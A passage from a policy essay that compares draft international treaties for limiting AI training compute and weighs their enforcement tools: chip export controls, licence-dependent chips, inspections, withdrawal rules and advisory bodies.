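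Neither draft improves much on requisitions as a source of money, since both rely on assessed dues and set no specific penalty for paying late. The later draft is less exposed to default because each power would pay for its own intelligence work anyway.

*A Narrow Path* comes closest to Hamilton's idea of laws that act on individuals. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its measures include developer licences, approval before training, remote off-switches, inspectors and a chip register. They do not list surprise inspections, whistleblower protection or export controls, so the plan appears stronger against known developers than hidden ones.

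The drafts also disagree about how easily a member should be able to leave. Both MIRI drafts require a departing country to remove or disable its large chip clusters, which would keep it from collecting chips lawfully and then starting a huge training run. But a government that had decided to race might refuse. Finke's shorter notice period protects signatories from outsiders. The fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about four months, so a signatory that saw a non-member start one would have time to respond.

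Finke found that none of eight earlier treaties on weapons and the environment defined when its purpose had been achieved. The paper recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out what conditions must be met before governments raise it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. Under the Articles, Rhode Island could keep the old arrangement by refusing to agree, but a government that refused here might end the limit.

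### Penalties that need no world government

Both MIRI drafts allow a party to use cyberattacks or airstrikes as a last resort, and the council would judge only afterwards whether the attack was right. That threat is hard to believe when the target is a nuclear power. Governments could apply three milder penalties using only the officials they already have.

The most direct penalty is to refuse chips. Under the book's draft treaty, parties would normally deny AI chips and the machines that make them to any country outside it. Countries that stayed out would lose suppliers, as under the Montreal Protocol. This would hurt most countries badly because they have no chip industry of their own.

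One government can impose a serious penalty without a treaty, as the United States already does. In October 2022 and October 2023 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its controls also cover the machines that make them. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly succeeded in slowing the spread of the most advanced chips, although some still reach restricted buyers through third countries. Chinese companies can also still rent similar computing power through cloud services, which American officials have proposed rules to restrict.

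The American chip controls are a rule that one country imposes on a rival, not an agreed limit. China has promised nothing, so it cannot get the chips back by keeping a promise. The controls put no cap on American training runs and give neither side a right to inspect the other. They may also leave the United States with nothing to threaten, because if China has already lost the chips, it loses nothing more by refusing to limit its training. To turn the controls into a penalty for breaking an agreement, the United States would have to accept a limit itself and offer to relax the controls in return for restraint that it could verify.

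Export controls also weaken as the target learns to make its own chips. Ansari cites a model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's chip industry, and estimates that today's concentration of chip manufacturing could erode between about 2032 and 2036. If work began now, secure meters would reach wide use between about 2032 and 2034, which might be just as the power to require them was disappearing.

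Broader penalties, such as tariffs, asset freezes and visa bans, do not depend on who makes the chips. But they do more harm to the countries that impose them because they disrupt trade unrelated to AI. Countries would therefore be more tempted to leave them to others.

A country that broke the agreement could also lose something the agreement provides. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to shared AI infrastructure, which would matter to a country that could not build its own but hardly at all to the United States or China. To put pressure on those two, the parties could use chips that need regular permission from several governments to keep working. In one design, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. An offender would depend on the other governments to renew its licences, so they could punish a breach by doing nothing, just as a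 state under the Articles could default on a requisition by doing nothing.

Governments may refuse chips that stop working when a licence lapses, because a country that ran its hospitals and banks on them would be giving foreign governments the power to shut those services down. Requiring several countries to agree before a licence lapses would make abuse less likely, but it would also let any one of them protect an ally by withholding agreement.

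### Objections to a binding limit

The later MIRI draft strengthens the worry that inspection may expose secrets. A developer that planned a run above 10²² operations would have to let the treaty's technical staff examine all its training code and data. The staff would then pass everything they learned to the United States and China, so each power would see the other's methods. Under the earlier draft, the agency would keep the details to itself unless it found a violation, but this would require each power to trust the agency.

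Supporters reply that the inspectors could not take data away, and that some checks reveal little because counting chips or restricting the connections between them requires no access to code. Scher and colleagues still list leaked secrets as a drawback of their plan, but think it is worth accepting to avoid a race. A government that thinks the danger is small would weigh those two risks differently.

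Others fear that limits would entrench the leaders' advantage. Ansari reports concern about American dominance and "AI protectionism", particularly in countries with little computing power of their own. Scher and colleagues can answer that a cap restrains the leaders most, since few others can afford to exceed it, and they list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks. They also argue that an unrestrained race could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This answer is good for future models but weaker for existing ones, because their agreement would let companies keep using models they had already trained above the limit while forbidding newcomers to train equivalent ones. Shared access would reduce that advantage if the leaders actually provided it.

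Governments may not want a limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but they expect leaders to change their minds as they come to understand the danger. In the meantime, they describe a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information about data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate a cap. The book's draft opposes small first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and waiting may not make it clearer. The gradual route seems more likely to begin, but it does not guarantee that governments would go beyond the easy stages.

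The hardest objection is that a bad treaty may be worse than none. If inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the computing power that governments choose to show them, and an honest country falls behind a dishonest one while believing itself safe. Ansari warns against false security and against laws that rely on technology nobody has built. Al Ramiah and colleagues make a similar case for stronger treaties, arguing that people ignore unenforced rules and that enforcement without verification encourages secret evasion.

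Scher and Thiergart answer that access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk into a data centre and stay there do not have to wait for a secure meter. That is convincing for declared sites but does not help with hidden ones. Hidden sites would be less of a problem under a limit of 10²⁷ than under one of 10²⁴, because a cheat would need far more chips to exceed it. But the higher limit would also allow much more capable models, and people who fear those models may think that defeats the purpose.

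### What an advisory body could still do

A body that can only advise avoids most of these objections because it doesn't need to demand secrets or enforce a limit. It could still settle what the words in a future agreement mean. For example, chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so a developer may report a smaller run by counting operations one way rather than another. The MIRI drafts deal with this by using the higher of two counts. Governments also need to decide whether fine-tuning an old model counts as a new run.

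Governments benefit from using common definitions, which make results from abroad easier to understand. A country that adopts them gives up no advantage if a rival does not. The same is true of shared tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of tests to track how much computing power a given level of ability requires. If a developer reached that level with less computing power, an expert panel would know that any compute limit needed to be lowered. The panel would be useful even to a government that regulated only its own companies.

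Early warning is harder to get when reporting is voluntary. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, but a company may prefer not to report a failure that no outsider has noticed. An advisory body can make reporting easier by protecting confidential information and removing names, although it will probably still hear less about the most embarrassing cases.

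Advice can also put some pressure on governments. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, sets common standards and has countries review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. Ansari mentions it as a model for AI and recommends starting now on shared standards for chip registers, secure hardware and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The main risk is that governments will use this work as a reason to do nothing more. But it would save time if they later agreed on a limit. The book's draft gives each country 120 days to find and list its large chip clusters, and a country that already kept a register to a common standard could do most of that on the first day.
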